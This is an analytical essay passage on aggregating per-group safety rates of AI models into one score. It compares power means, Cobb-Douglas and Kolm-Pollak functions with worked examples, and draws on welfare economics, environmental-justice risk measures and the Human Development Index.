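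Kinney concedes that this objection has "significant power" when the utilities represent the well-being of real people, but replies that the agents behind the accuracy and fairness measures are imaginary. User groups consist of real people, so someone who wants to average their safety scores cannot use this reply. Kinney also notes that a different requirement, that the overall score must favour a lottery every agent prefers, does not force that score to be a weighted sum.

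### Priority, the minimum and the product

Parfit (1997) discusses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's case of a parent who can help either of two children. Nagel thinks it is more urgent to help the child who is worse off, even though the other would benefit more. A utilitarian would consider only the size of the benefits. On the priority view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, regardless of how well off other people are. A group with a safety rate of 0.70 would therefore have the same claim to improvement if it were the model's only user group.

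The power mean fits the priority view closely. At p = −1, the value of one more point for a group with rate s is proportional to 1/s², whatever the other groups score. This factor is 2.04 at a rate of 0.70 and 1.02 at 0.99. The priority view is therefore the most direct reason for using an exponent below 1.

Sattinger recounts the economist Amartya Sen's objection to adding up utilities. If one person gets more well-being than another from the same income, maximizing the sum can make their well-being even more unequal. In the same way, a developer with limited time and money who maximizes average safety will work on the groups whose scores take the least of both to raise, perhaps the speakers of languages with plenty of training data.

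Raising a neglected group's weight may not solve the problem. Fan and colleagues describe an imaginary delivery company whose software neglects some locations. When the engineers increase the reward for deliveries there, the software starts to neglect other locations. A weighted sum allows this because its exponent is 1, and a group's points become worth more as the group falls behind only when the exponent is below 1.

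A weakness of the argument is that the priority view concerns how well off people are overall, and a safety rate measures only a small part of that. A group with a low score might be well off in most other ways.

The philosopher John Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing who they will be, but did not let them assume an equal chance of being anyone. Cousins turns this into a game in which one player designs a society and an opponent then chooses her place in it. Because the opponent will choose the worst place, the designer should make that place as good as possible, which means ranking societies by their minimum welfare. Weaker opponents lead to rankings by the average and the other power means. The argument is somewhat persuasive for AI models, because developers often don't know who will use them, and population weights may be little more than guesses.

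Cousins explains that the minimum treats any transfer to a worse-off group as an improvement, however much is lost in the transfer. A model with 0.701 for all four groups would beat Model A, even though, with 1,000 cases per group, it would give 867 more unsafe responses to the first three groups combined and only one fewer to the fourth. Cousins cites the philosopher Robert Nozick's complaint that Rawls's theory is too averse to risk, and this example supports it. A variant called leximin compares the lowest scores first and, if they tie, the next lowest. Unlike the plain minimum, it ranks Model A above a model with 0.70 for everyone, but it would still choose the model with 0.701 over Model A.

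Bargaining theory offers a defence of Cobb-Douglas. Economists call the function the Nash product, after the mathematician John Nash, whose theory selects the deal with the highest product of the parties' gains. Fan and colleagues compare giving two users scores of 10 and 0 with giving them 4 and 4. The first option has the higher average, 5 against 4, but its product is 0, against 16 for the second.

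The advantage of Cobb-Douglas is that multiplying one group's scores by the same number for every model doesn't change the ranking. No other exponent guarantees this. Suppose the grader for the first group is so strict that it passes only half the responses it should. Under Cobb-Douglas, Model A stays ahead of Model B. At p = −1, B leads 0.900 to 0.897 without the error, but A leads 0.731 to 0.720 with it. Nash's bargaining argument carries over less well, because it multiplies what each party gains compared with having no deal, and a safety rate of zero is not what users would have without the model.

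### Levelling down

Some philosophers value equality for its own sake. Derek Parfit pressed the levelling-down objection against them in his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?* and later work. *Why Levelling Down could be Worse for Prioritarianism than for Egalitarianism* (Persson, 2008) summarizes the objection as the claim that it is absurd for a change to be better in one way when all it does is reduce the well-being of the better-off.

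Gap measures have this problem. Lowering the scores of Model A's first three groups to 0.70 gives a perfect result on every one, including Atkinson's index. Cousins cites research showing that tightening a fairness constraint can lower overall welfare and even leave the disadvantaged group worse off.

Levelling down can't raise a power mean M, because none of the factors that set M's response to a group's score (w, s^(p − 1) and M^(1 − p)) can be negative. If the exponent is finite and all the scores are above zero, making a better-served group less safe lowers M. At p = −1, levelling Model A down lowers M from 0.897 to 0.70. The minimum stays at 0.70 throughout, so a tester who uses it would not notice the loss.

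Subtracting a penalty for inequality from the average is riskier, because the result can rise when some groups' scores fall. Rosenfeld and Xu list one such welfare function, the average minus a constant times the variance (the average squared distance from the mean). With a constant of 10, Model A scores 0.760. If its first three groups fall from 0.99 to 0.95, its score rises to 0.770.

Moderate egalitarians reply to Parfit that levelling down is always worse all things considered, because the loss outweighs the gain in equality. Parfit (2012) answers that a theory is already implausible if it treats levelling down as an improvement in any respect.

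The levelling-down objection applies to the power mean only under some justifications. One describes the function as the average times one minus the inequality index, so levelling down improves the second factor while worsening the first. Levelling down improves nothing if the function is instead described as a sum of separate values, one for each group. Both descriptions rank outcomes identically, so someone who agrees with Parfit can keep the function and justify it as giving priority to the worse off.

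Larry Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, argues that egalitarians can resist the objection, and Persson argues that levelling down could be a worse problem for the priority view. Temkin has a point when a model treats similar people differently. If a model answers the same question less safely because a user mentions her weight, she can reasonably complain of unfairness as well as danger. Making the answers equally unsafe for everyone would end the unfairness but leave her in the same danger. The gap between groups is therefore worth publishing next to the total score, but models should not be ranked by it.

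## Should the function be applied to safety rates or to harm rates?

A harm rate is one minus the safety rate, so an average ranks models the same way on either. Model A has an average safety rate of 0.9175 and an average harm rate of 8.25%, while Model B has 0.90 and 10%, so A ranks first on both. With most other power means, the ranking can depend on which rate a tester puts into the formula.

Model A's harm rates are 1%, 1%, 1% and 30%, and Model B's are 10% for every group. Cobb-Douglas turns A's four rates into

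(0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.30)^(1/4) = 0.023

or 2.3%, while B's total is 10%. Lower is better for harm, so A wins by a factor of more than four, a much bigger lead than it has under the average. With the harmonic mean, the verdict reverses. B leads on safety rates, 0.900 to 0.897, but A leads on harm rates, 1.3% to 10%.

A power mean with an exponent below 1 gives extra weight to low values, so it emphasizes the groups the model serves worst when applied to safety rates, but the groups it serves best when applied to harm rates. Under Cobb-Douglas with four equally weighted groups, halving any group's harm rate lowers the combined harm rate by 16%. Cutting one group's rate from 1% to 0.5% therefore counts as much as cutting another's from 30% to 15%, although with 1,000 cases per group the first change prevents 5 unsafe responses and the second prevents 150. If a model gave one group no unsafe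 responses, its combined harm rate would be a perfect zero, regardless of the rates for the other groups.

Researchers have made this mistake with real risks. Levy, Chemerynski and Tuchmann (2006), in *Incorporating concepts of inequality and inequity into health benefits analysis*, chose Atkinson's index to measure how unequally pollution harms people's health. Levy and other researchers later applied it to deaths from power plant emissions, air quality in Detroit and toxic releases in Maine. Maguire and Sheriff (2011) pointed out in *Comparing Distributions of Environmental Outcomes for Regulatory Environmental Justice Analysis* that using a risk in place of an income in the formula gives the most weight to the people who are best off.

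Sheriff and Maguire (2013) show in *Ranking Distributions of Environmental Outcomes Across Population Groups* that taking the reciprocal of the risk doesn't reliably solve the problem either. For a language model, the reciprocal of the harm rate is the number of responses per unsafe one, a natural figure to report. Model A gives 100 responses per unsafe one to each of its first three groups and 3.3 to the fourth, while Model B gives 10 to every group. Cobb-Douglas puts A ahead by 43 to 10. The harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the average harm rate, also puts A ahead, by 12.1 to 10. Only exponents below −1 penalize A's failure on the fourth group.

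### Exponents for harms

Cousins derives a separate rule for harms by reversing the transfer principle. Moving harm from a worse-off group to a better-off one, without changing the average or which group is worse off, must never raise the combined harm score. Together with the five standard axioms, this requires an exponent of 1 or more.

Applying Cobb-Douglas to harm rates can penalize a more equal model. The variant of Model A with safety rates of 0.99, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.71 has harm rates of 1%, 1%, 2% and 29%, so one percentage point of harm has moved from the fourth group to the third. Under Cobb-Douglas, this change raises the combined harm rate from 2.3% to 2.8%. Under CES with p = 2, it lowers the combined rate from 15.0% to 14.6%.

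To get the total at p = 2, we square each harm rate, average the squares and take the square root. For Model A, the squares are 0.0001 three times and 0.09 once. They average 0.0226, and the square root is 0.150, or 15.0%. Model B's total is still 10%, so it wins clearly. B overtakes A near p = 1.22, where a point of harm for the fourth group counts as much as about 2.1 points for another group. At p = 2, it counts as much as 30 points, because the fourth group's harm rate is 30 times as high as the others'. As p goes to infinity, the total approaches the highest harm rate of any group, which gives the same ranking as the worst-group score.

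Cousins tested these exponents by training a program to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. The training minimized the power mean of the errors for five racial groups, instead of the average error, with exponents from 1 to 32. At p = 1, the program did poorly for the smaller groups in a population that was 85% white. As the exponent rose, errors generally increased for white and Asian people and fell for the other groups. The Black group, 9.6% of the population, improved first, and the Native American group, about 1%, improved sharply at higher exponents. The gains were less reliable on new data, because the program had partly fit chance patterns in the small groups' training examples.

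The bargaining argument for Cobb-Douglas, that the deal chosen should be the one with the highest product of everyone's gains, also has no simple counterpart for harms. *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues, 2026) studies decisions where a single outcome harms different people to different degrees, such as where to put a landfill. Choosing one model for all users is a similar decision. When the outcome is a benefit, maximizing the product of people's utilities gives the same result as two other well-known standards of fairness, one of them a market in which everyone has the same budget. When people divide up chores, the three standards no longer give the same result. For shared harms such as the landfill, even the market solution can be unfair. For the general case, the paper proposes first converting the problem into one about benefits.

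### Why the penalty fades near 1

Applying the function to safety rates with an exponent below 1 at least penalizes the right group. But the penalty is small when the rates are close to 1, and an approximation shows why.

Write each group's score as μ + d, where μ is the weighted mean and d is the group's distance from it. If d is small compared with μ, then

(μ + d)^p ≈ μ^p × (1 + p × d/μ + p(p − 1)/2 × d²/μ²)

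Now take the weighted average over the groups. The distances average zero, so the middle term disappears, and the squared distances average to the variance. Raising the result to the power 1/p multiplies the small remaining term by 1/p, which leaves

M_p ≈ mean − (1 − p) × variance / (2 × mean)

For a given exponent, the formula gives a larger penalty when the scores are more spread out and a smaller one when their mean is higher. Model A's safety rates have a variance of 0.0158 and a mean of 0.9175, so the formula gives a Cobb-Douglas penalty of 0.0086. The exact penalty is 0.0097. The harm rates have the same variance, because subtracting every score from 1 doesn't change the distances between them, but their mean is only 0.0825. According to the formula, moving the exponent one step away from 1 therefore has about 11 times as much effect on harm rates as on safety rates. The approximation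 is rough here because the fourth group is so far from the mean. The exact effect at p = 2 is 0.068, seven times the Cobb-Douglas penalty on safety rates.

When the function is applied to safety rates, the penalty shrinks faster than the harm as models get safer. If developers cut every harm rate by a factor of ten, Model A harms its groups in 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.1% and 3% of cases, and Model B harms each of them in 1%. The variance falls by a factor of 100, and A's Cobb-Douglas penalty drops from about one percentage point to less than a hundredth of a point. The exponent at which B overtakes A moves from −0.74 to about −19. When the function is applied to harm rates, that exponent stays at 1.22, because dividing every rate by ten doesn't change their ratios.

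Maguire and Sheriff compare this to a society of billionaires whose fortunes differ by only a few dollars. Atkinson's index would show almost no inequality in their wealth or in people's chances of not dying from cancer. The differences in cancer risk can still be important, because even a tiny fraction of a person's chance of survival can be worth a lot to her. The Gini coefficient has the same problem. Model A's Gini coefficient is 0.06 on safety rates and 0.66 on harm rates.

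Cousins describes a more general version of the effect. If we add a constant to every score, take a power mean with any exponent and then subtract the constant, the result gets closer to the average as the constant grows. For example, adding 10 to each of Model A's safety rates raises its Cobb-Douglas total from 0.908 to 0.917 after we subtract the 10. This also follows from the approximation, because the constant increases the mean but not the variance.

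A safety rate is 1 minus a harm rate, and 1 is a large constant compared with harm rates of a few percent. Subtracting the harm rates from a smaller constant can change the ranking. If a tester treated a harm rate of 40% as the worst possible result and scored each group by how far its harm rate was below 40%, Model A would score 0.39, 0.39, 0.39 and 0.10, and Model B would score 0.30 for every group. Cobb-Douglas would then give B the higher combined score, 0.300 to 0.278.

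### Can relabelling fix it?

Cousins shows that, except for the average and the worst case, a tester cannot avoid the problem by finding an exponent for safety rates that matches a given exponent for harms. This is true for any linear conversion of harm to safety, whatever constant the tester subtracts the harms from.

The reason is that the two scales give a point different values. At p = 2 on harm rates, a point for Model A's fourth group is worth 30 points for the first group. If the first group's harm rate fell to 0.1%, it would be worth 300 points, and its value would grow without limit as that rate approached zero. On safety rates, the same improvement moves the first group only from 0.99 to 0.999, so under Cobb-Douglas the value of the fourth group's point rises only from 1.41 to 1.43 points. A lower exponent would raise both of these values, but there would still be a limit as the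 first group's harm rate approached zero. The average avoids the problem because a point for one group is always worth one point for another on both scales. The worst case avoids it because the group with the highest harm rate also has the lowest safety rate.

A nonlinear relabelling can give the same ranking as applying p = 2 to harm rates. One example is to score each group as 1/h² and take the harmonic mean, which is 44 for Model A and 100 for Model B. Cousins sets such relabellings aside because they give biased scores when the number of test cases is limited. They are also unnecessary, since a tester who wants that ranking can use the harm rates directly.

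### The dispute over income formulas

The risk analyst Tony Cox thinks these problems are a reason not to use income formulas for risks at all. In *Why Income Inequality Indexes Do Not Apply to Health Risks* (2012), he argues that using Atkinson's index this way is neither logically coherent nor necessarily ethically desirable. The index can rank two policies differently depending on whether an analyst enters the chance of dying or the chance of surviving. It also gives the same inequality score to risks of 0.001 and 0.0002 as to risks of 1 and 0.2, because the ratio is the same. Cox adds that people face many risks at once and that these change over time.

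Harper, Ruder and colleagues (2013), in *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses*, list other differences between income and risk. An income can be almost any size, but a risk must lie between 0 and 1, and people can't transfer risk to each other as they can money. They think these differences are less stark than they look, because policies do shift risks between people. Developers similarly shift risks between users when they choose which languages or groups to focus their safety work on.

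Sheriff and Maguire (2020), in *Health Risk, Inequality Indexes, and Environmental Justice*, accept part of Cox's criticism but reject its conclusion. Like Cousins, they use an exponent above 1 for harms. To address the conflict between results based on death rates and those based on survival rates, they also require a "mirror property", which for rates means that the overall harm rate and the overall safety rate must add up to 1. They prove that the power mean, which Atkinson's index uses, doesn't have this property and that another function does.

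The proof covers outcomes with different upper limits. Raising the limit slightly changes the complementary scores just as lowering every group's harm by the same amount would. If the property holds at every limit, then lowering every group's harm by one point must lower the combined harm by exactly one point. The average meets this condition, but most other power means do not.

A harm rate cannot exceed 1, so the proof is less restrictive for safety tests. A tester can apply p = 2 to the harm rates and define total safety as one minus the result. This gives Model A 0.850 and Model B 0.90, and the harm and safety totals always rank the models the same way. The disadvantage is that total safety is no longer a power mean of the safety rates, so the tester has to explain in the report that the calculation uses harm rates.

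The reply to the rest of Cox's objection is weaker. Cox wants axioms designed for probabilities. Sheriff and Maguire instead imagine someone who will receive one of the population's risks at random, and they assume that she dislikes unequal risks. But to someone who cares only about whether she is harmed, an even chance of facing a 20% risk or no risk is the same as a 10% risk. Her dislike of unequal risks therefore needs another justification, such as priority for the worse off. Sheriff and Maguire also concede that their method holds everything else about people's lives constant. A group's harm rate on one test leaves out the other risks it faces, whichever function is used.

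### The Kolm-Pollak equivalent

The function that Sheriff and Maguire recommend takes its name from the economists Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak. For harm rates it is

K = (1/k) × ln(w₁ × e^(k × h₁) + w₂ × e^(k × h₂) + …)

where e is the base of the natural logarithm, about 2.718, and k is a positive number that sets how strongly the tester dislikes inequality. Like the power mean, K is an equally distributed equivalent, the harm rate that would be just as bad if every group had it. It approaches the average as k goes to zero and the highest harm rate as k goes to infinity.

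At k = 5, Model A's four exponentials are 1.051, 1.051, 1.051 and 4.482. Their average is 1.909, the logarithm of that is 0.647, and dividing by 5 gives a combined harm rate of 12.9%. Model B's combined harm rate is lower, at 10%, so B ranks as safer. At k = 1, Model A's combined harm rate is 9.1%, so A ranks as safer. The two models tie near k = 2.

To check the mirror property, put the safety rates into the version for goods, which has a minus sign in front and in each exponent:

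−(1/k) × ln(w₁ × e^(−k × s₁) + w₂ × e^(−k × s₂) + …)

Since s = 1 − h, each e^(−k × s) equals e^(−k) × e^(k × h). The factor e^(−k) is the same for every group, so it can be factored out of the sum, and its logarithm is −k. The expression then becomes 1 − K. At k = 5, Model A's total safety is therefore 0.871, or one minus its total harm of 0.129, and Model A scores worse than Model B on either scale.

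The function accepts any number, including zero, so a group with a safety rate of 0 lowers the total without bringing it to zero. For example, four equally weighted groups with safety rates of 1, 1, 1 and 0 get a total safety of 0.27 at k = 5, compared with 0 under Cobb-Douglas.

For example, Sheriff and Maguire applied the function to an American proposal to limit formaldehyde, a chemical linked to cancer, in pressed wood. Without the rule, the average risk of fatal cancer was 1.22 per million, and the equivalent was 1.35. Under the proposal, these fell to 1.18 and 1.29, and a stricter standard lowered both further. The averages would have ranked the three options in the same order, so the example doesn't show what happens when equality and the average conflict. *A scalable optimization approach for equitable facility location* (2024) applies the function to the distances residents have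 to travel.

One drawback is that k depends on the unit of measurement. At k = 1, Model A ranks first when harm rates are written as 0.01 and 0.30. If a tester writes them as 1 and 30 and keeps k at 1, A's total becomes 28.6 against Model B's 10, so B ranks first. To keep the same judgement, the tester has to divide k by 100 when multiplying the rates by 100. A published k therefore can't be interpreted without its unit. The exponent of a power mean doesn't depend on the unit.

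Kolm-Pollak's other drawback matters more as models improve. Its penalty depends on the difference between two groups' harm rates, not their ratio, so it also shrinks when all the rates are low. The table compares the original models with the versions that are ten times safer. It gives every total as harm, which is one minus the total for rules that use safety rates. Model B's total is 10% in the first comparison and 1% in the second.

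| Rule | Model A's total harm | Better model | A's total harm, ten times safer | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 8.25% | A | 0.825% | A |
| Cobb-Douglas on safety rates | 9.2% | A | 0.833% | A |
| Harmonic mean on safety rates | 10.3% | B | 0.841% | A |
| Cobb-Douglas on harm rates | 2.3% | A | 0.23% | A |
| p = 2 on harm rates | 15.0% | B | 1.50% | B |
| Kolm-Pollak, k = 1 | 9.1% | A | 0.833% | A |
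| Kolm-Pollak, k = 5 | 12.9% | B | 0.865% | A |

Under the harmonic mean on safety rates and under Kolm-Pollak at k = 5, the winner changes from B to A even though every harm rate has fallen by the same proportion. With Kolm-Pollak, a tester could prevent this by raising k. Sheriff and Maguire match k to an exponent p by multiplying p − 1 by the sum of the harm rates and dividing by the sum of their squares. For p = 2, this gives k = 5.6 for the eight harm rates of the original models. For the safer models it gives k = 56, and B wins again. But Sheriff and Maguire warn in their 2013 working paper that analysts should set k once for each kind of outcome, because the results are not comparable otherwise. Testers who reset k for each generation of models could not use the scores to tell whether the newer ones were better.

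Whether the verdict should change depends on what makes a group badly off. Choosing B over A prevents 200 unsafe responses per 1,000 cases in the fourth group and causes 270 more across the other three. With the safer models, it prevents 20 and causes 27. Someone who thinks the first exchange is worthwhile could still reject the second, because a group with a safety rate of 97% is no longer very badly off and has less claim to priority. This view is reasonable if the unsafe responses are minor, but harder to defend if they include advice that could kill someone, since the fourth group still faces 30 times the risk of the others. Harm rates with an exponent above 1 are therefore the better choice for tests of severe harm, and they still work when all the safety rates are close to 1.

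## Are evaluation scores enough like goods for substitution between them to mean anything?

An economist who writes a CES function for food and clothing can check it against what people buy. A shopper with a fixed budget swaps one good for the other until another swap would not make her better off. If a coat costs as much as 30 meals, one more coat is then worth about 30 meals to her. The elasticity of substitution measures how that rate changes with her mix of goods, and the economist can estimate it from what she buys at other prices.

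Economists estimate the elasticity of substitution between food and clothing from what people buy at different prices, and better data could correct an estimate of 0.5. Nobody buys safety scores for Bengali speakers or English speakers, so an elasticity of 0.5 between those scores is the tester's value judgement, which no amount of test data could correct.

*Mashup Indices of Development* (Ravallion, 2011) distinguishes composite indices by whether theory guides their weights. Gross domestic product adds up goods using market prices as weights, and economists have a theory of when those prices are defensible. A "mashup index" combines whatever data its producer can find, using weights the producer is almost free to choose. One example is *Newsweek*'s 2010 ranking of the world's best countries. Finland came first, but Ravallion could not tell what "best" meant. A combined safety score is also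 a mashup index, even if its formula comes from the economics of production and prices.

The closest thing to a price is what an improvement costs the developer. Suppose a point for Model A's fourth group costs twice as much as a point for any other group, and the developer is content with the present balance of scores. With equal weights, that choice fits an exponent of −1, which makes a point for the fourth group worth two points for any other. But the choice reflects only the developer's priorities or its fear of bad publicity, and the users in the fourth group had no part in it.

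### Budgets and consumers

A developer can often make one group safer without making another less safe, whereas a shopper on a fixed budget has to give up food to get more clothing. If better training data raises the score for Model A's fourth group from 0.70 to 0.85 and leaves the others at 0.99, the new model scores higher than the old one at every exponent. The choice of exponent can change the ranking of two models only when each is safer than the other for at least one group, as with A and B.

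Developers face some real conflicts because their staff and money are limited. But the marginal rate of substitution describes only which trades the tester would accept. Whether anyone has to make those trades depends on how models are trained.

Substitution between goods also assumes that the same person gets both. A warm coat can make up for some missed meals because the person who misses the meals also wears the coat. A user in Model A's fourth group gets nothing from the 0.99 that the model scores for the other three, even though those scores make up for her group's score in the total. Bilingual users are an exception. Someone who speaks English and Bengali can ask in whichever language gets safer answers, so the two scores are substitutes for her. For most users, the function weighs one person's interests against another's, so we can defend it only as a social welfare function.

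### Where is zero?

Cobb-Douglas compares scores by their ratios, which are meaningful only if the scale's zero is meaningful. For example, a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius doubles the number, but the same rise in Fahrenheit is from 50 to 68. Welsch's *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices* gives temperature as an example of an interval scale, on which both the unit and the zero are conventions. Its example of a ratio scale is mass, which can be measured in pounds or kilograms but has the same zero in both.

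A safety rate seems to have a real zero, since a model can behave unsafely in every case. But a tester might decide that a model with a rate of 0.60 or less is useless and count 0.60 as zero, leaving 1 where it is. Each rate s then becomes (s − 0.60)/0.40. Model A's rates become 0.975, 0.975, 0.975 and 0.25, and Model B's become 0.75. (This is the earlier example of treating a 40% harm rate as the worst possible result, with the scores stretched to run from 0 to 1.)

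| | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, original scale | 0.918 | 0.900 | A |
| Average, 0.60 as zero | 0.794 | 0.750 | A |
| Cobb-Douglas, original scale | 0.908 | 0.900 | A |
| Cobb-Douglas, 0.60 as zero | 0.694 | 0.750 | B |

Moving the zero scales all differences between scores by the same proportion, so the ranking by average stays the same. The Cobb-Douglas ranking, however, reverses once the zero is above about 0.36. Testers who correct for guessing can set it above that level without noticing. On a test with two possible answers per question, guessing gets about half the questions right, so they count 0.50 as zero, and B then leads A by 0.800 to 0.783 under Cobb-Douglas.

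Changing the test cases can have the same effect as moving the zero. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 cases for each group are so easy that both models always handle them safely. If the tester drops them as uninformative, 400 cases per group remain. Model A behaves safely in 390 of them for each of the first three groups and in 100 for the fourth, while Model B does so in 300 for every group. Those rates are 0.975, 0.25 and 0.75 again. So the Cobb-Douglas ranking of the models based on safety rates depends on how many easy cases the tester included.

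Harm rates don't have this problem. Dropping the easy cases multiplies every harm rate by 2.5, and a rate of zero stays at zero. At p = 2, A's total harm rises from 15.0% to 37.6% and B's from 10% to 25%, so B still ranks better by the same ratio. This holds only if every group has the same share of easy cases.

### The theorems in favour of Cobb-Douglas

Cobb-Douglas has an advantage when components are measured in different units, because changing a unit can't reverse whether the combined score rises or falls. Welsch gives an example from the Netherlands, where between 1980 and 1985 sulphur dioxide pollution fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare while phosphorus pollution rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The plain average fell from 258 to 255, which suggests an improvement. But phosphorus can also be expressed as the amount of nitrogen that would do the same damage, which is ten times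 as much. The phosphorus figures then become 3,060 and 3,100, and the average rises from 1,635 to 1,650. The geometric mean, which is Cobb-Douglas with equal weights, falls on either measure, from 253.5 to 249.0 or from 801.6 to 787.4.

*Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Weymark and Tsui, 1997) proves that this is not a coincidence. *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel, 2023) sets out the three assumptions behind one of its theorems. The first is the continuity axiom that also lies behind the power mean. The second is a weaker form of monotonicity, under which a model that scores higher than another for every group must rank above it. The third is that the ranking doesn't change when each group's scores are multiplied by a positive number, which must be the same for every model but can differ between groups.

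For scores that are zero or above, only Cobb-Douglas functions meet all three. Multiplying a group's scores by a constant adds a constant to their logarithms. If such rescaling can never change how two models rank, the ranking can depend only on the differences between their logarithms in each group. The only continuous rules that rank models consistently on this basis are weighted sums of logarithms, which are logarithms of Cobb-Douglas functions. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and some may be zero.

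If scores can be negative, the only rule left is to follow one group's score and ignore the others, which economists call a dictatorship. Safety rates can't be negative, but they can become negative when rescaled. For example, if 0.60 becomes 0 and 1 stays at 1, a rate of 0.55 becomes −0.125.

*Meaningful environmental indices* (Ebert and Welsch, 2004) addresses the same question for other kinds of scale. The table puts Welsch's summary of the main answers in terms of user groups.

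| What a tester may change without affecting the ranking | Rules that remain |
|---|---|
| Each group's zero and unit, separately | At most a dictatorship |
| Each group's zero separately, the unit only for all groups together | Weighted average |
| Each group's unit separately, with a fixed zero | Cobb-Douglas |
| The unit for all groups together, with a fixed zero | CES, if groups with equal scores under both models have no influence |

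The product form follows from the third row, so it matters whether group safety scores belong there. If they do, a tester may multiply the first three groups' scores by 70/99. Model A's rates are then 0.70 for all four groups, while Model B's are 0.636 for three groups and 0.90 for the fourth. Cobb-Douglas still puts A ahead, 0.700 to 0.694, as the theorem requires, but the inequality between groups has moved from A to B. Anyone who accepts this rescaling can no longer claim that Model A fails its fourth group, because that claim compares one group's level with another's. The usual reason for replacing the average is that one group is worse off than the others, but the theorem assumes that levels can't be compared between groups.

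Nebel notes that some philosophers and economists also dispute that, if a scale has no natural unit, the ranking must stay the same when each scale is rescaled separately. One reason to doubt this is that a tester can convert the weights along with the units. Welsch does this for pollutants that have a common effect. A kiloton of phosphorus feeds algae as much as ten kilotons of nitrogen, so a weighted sum with weights of 10 and 1 gives a consistent answer in any unit once the weights are converted, and there is no need for a rule that works without a known conversion rate.

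Cobb-Douglas doesn't depend on units, but it still favours unequal results when the components are harms, such as pollutants, so it doesn't protect the worst-off. Welsch also points out that the rule fixes the elasticity of substitution at 1, whether or not anyone thinks that is the right value.

If all the groups face equivalent tests, their harm rates belong in the last row. The tester can multiply all the rates by 2.5 by dropping easy questions, but can't rescale one group's rate alone, and a rate of zero stays zero. Any function in the CES family can therefore be used, including those with exponents above 1.

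### Do equal scores mean equal safety?

The tests behind the scores often aren't equivalent. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) is about a related problem, the chain of reasoning from a benchmark score to a decision to use a model. Two well-supported findings together support a third only if they concern the same system, cases, conditions, outcome and period. A shared label can hide a mismatch. A benchmark and a law firm may both include "legal tasks", but the benchmark's may be short questions with the relevant documents supplied, and the firm's may be open-ended research. Reynolds writes that putting each result on a scale from 0 to 1 "changes its numerical range, not what a difference means".

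A "safety rate" can measure different things for different groups. If a tester asks teenagers' questions about self-harm and pensioners' questions about investment fraud, a score of 0.90 on both doesn't mean that the two groups are equally safe, because the first set may be harder. This makes the average of the two scores hard to interpret. The result of a function with a low exponent is even harder to interpret, because it gives the most weight to the lowest score, which may be low because the test was hard.

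Giving every group the same questions, with checked translations where necessary, removes that difference but not differences between graders. Suppose the grader for the fourth group's language recognizes only half of the unsafe responses. Model A's measured harm rate for that group then falls from 30% to 15%, and Model B's from 10% to 5%. At p = 2 on harm rates, A's total drops from 15.0% to 7.5% and B's from 10% to 9.0%, so A now looks safer than B, even though the tester chose the function to detect failures like the one in A's fourth group.

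Cobb-Douglas on safety rates can handle a grader who is too strict but not one who is too lenient, because leniency multiplies the harm rates instead. In this example, A's lead grows from less than one point to four. Within the CES family, only Cobb-Douglas on harm rates can handle lenient graders, and it gives a model a better score for concentrating its harm on one group. Testers therefore have to make the scores comparable before combining them, for instance by having the same people regrade a sample from every group.

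Differences in severity raise the same problem even when graders and questions are identical. An answer that encourages someone to eat less may be poor advice for one user and dangerous for another who is already underweight. Model B has a harm rate of 10% in every group, but if an unsafe response does three times as much damage in the fourth group, the harm in common units is 10, 10, 10 and 30, and B no longer treats the groups equally. A tester with a rough idea of how severity differs can weight the harm rates by it before combining them. But choosing those weights is another judgement, and it may change the total more than the exponent does.

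A group's rate can also hide a failure inside the group. A safety rate of 0.90 could mean that every user faces a 10% risk with each question, or that a tenth of the users get unsafe answers every time. Reynolds describes a released data set in which researchers added irrelevant text to test questions and compared the scores before and after. Across 32 model-benchmark pairs, the median change in the average score was under one percentage point. Scores on individual questions typically changed by nearly seven points, but the gains and losses mostly cancelled out. Reynolds recommends keeping the results for individual questions so that others can later regroup them for different purposes.

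### The Human Development Index

The fullest precedent for replacing an average with Cobb-Douglas is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme has published since 1990. It combines three scores between 0 and 1 for each country, covering life expectancy, schooling and income per person. The HDI was the average of these scores until the 2010 report switched to their geometric mean, on the grounds that the average made the three perfect substitutes. The HDI still uses the geometric mean, as da Silva Vieira and colleagues note.

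These components resemble goods more than group safety scores do, because the same population lives the years, attends the schools and earns the income. Even so, the change produced results that few people would defend. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), Ravallion calculated how much extra income would keep a country's index constant if life expectancy fell by one year. In Zimbabwe, the poorest country, the amount was $0.51 per person per year, so a policy that raised annual income by 52 cents per person and cut life expectancy by a year would have raised the country's index. In the richest countries, a year was worth about $9,000. The highest value was over 17,000 times the lowest, although average income in the richest country was only 460 times that in the poorest.

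The formula shows where these numbers come from. The 2010 index measured life expectancy (L) from a lower bound of 20 years and the logarithm of income (Y) from a lower bound of $163. Dividing the effect of one more year by the effect of one more dollar gives

value of a year = Y × ln(Y/163) / (L − 20)

Zimbabwe had an income of $176 and a life expectancy of 47, so the value of an extra year of life expectancy is 176 × 0.077 / 27, or about $0.50. Income was so close to its lower bound that its score was only about 0.01, so a few cents raised it by a large percentage. With an average and the same bounds, an extra year would have been worth about 10% of income in every country, or $18 in Zimbabwe.

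The lower bound for income was Zimbabwe's income in 2008. If it had been $100, a year of life in Zimbabwe would have been worth about $3.70 under the geometric mean, seven times its value with the actual bound. Under the average, the value would have risen from $18 to $19. *Recasting Human Development Measures* (Anand, 2018) uses this sensitivity as one of several arguments for returning to the average. It also quotes Ravallion's calculation that Zimbabwe, with its schooling and income unchanged, would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to catch up with the next-lowest country.

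The same thing can happen with safety rates. Under Cobb-Douglas, a point for Model A's fourth group is worth 1.41 points for another group if zero means no safe responses. It is worth 3.9 points if the tester counts 0.60 as zero, and 30 points if the tester counts 0.69 as zero, which is just below the lowest score. Testers who use these functions on safety rates should therefore not set the zero by the worst result they observe.

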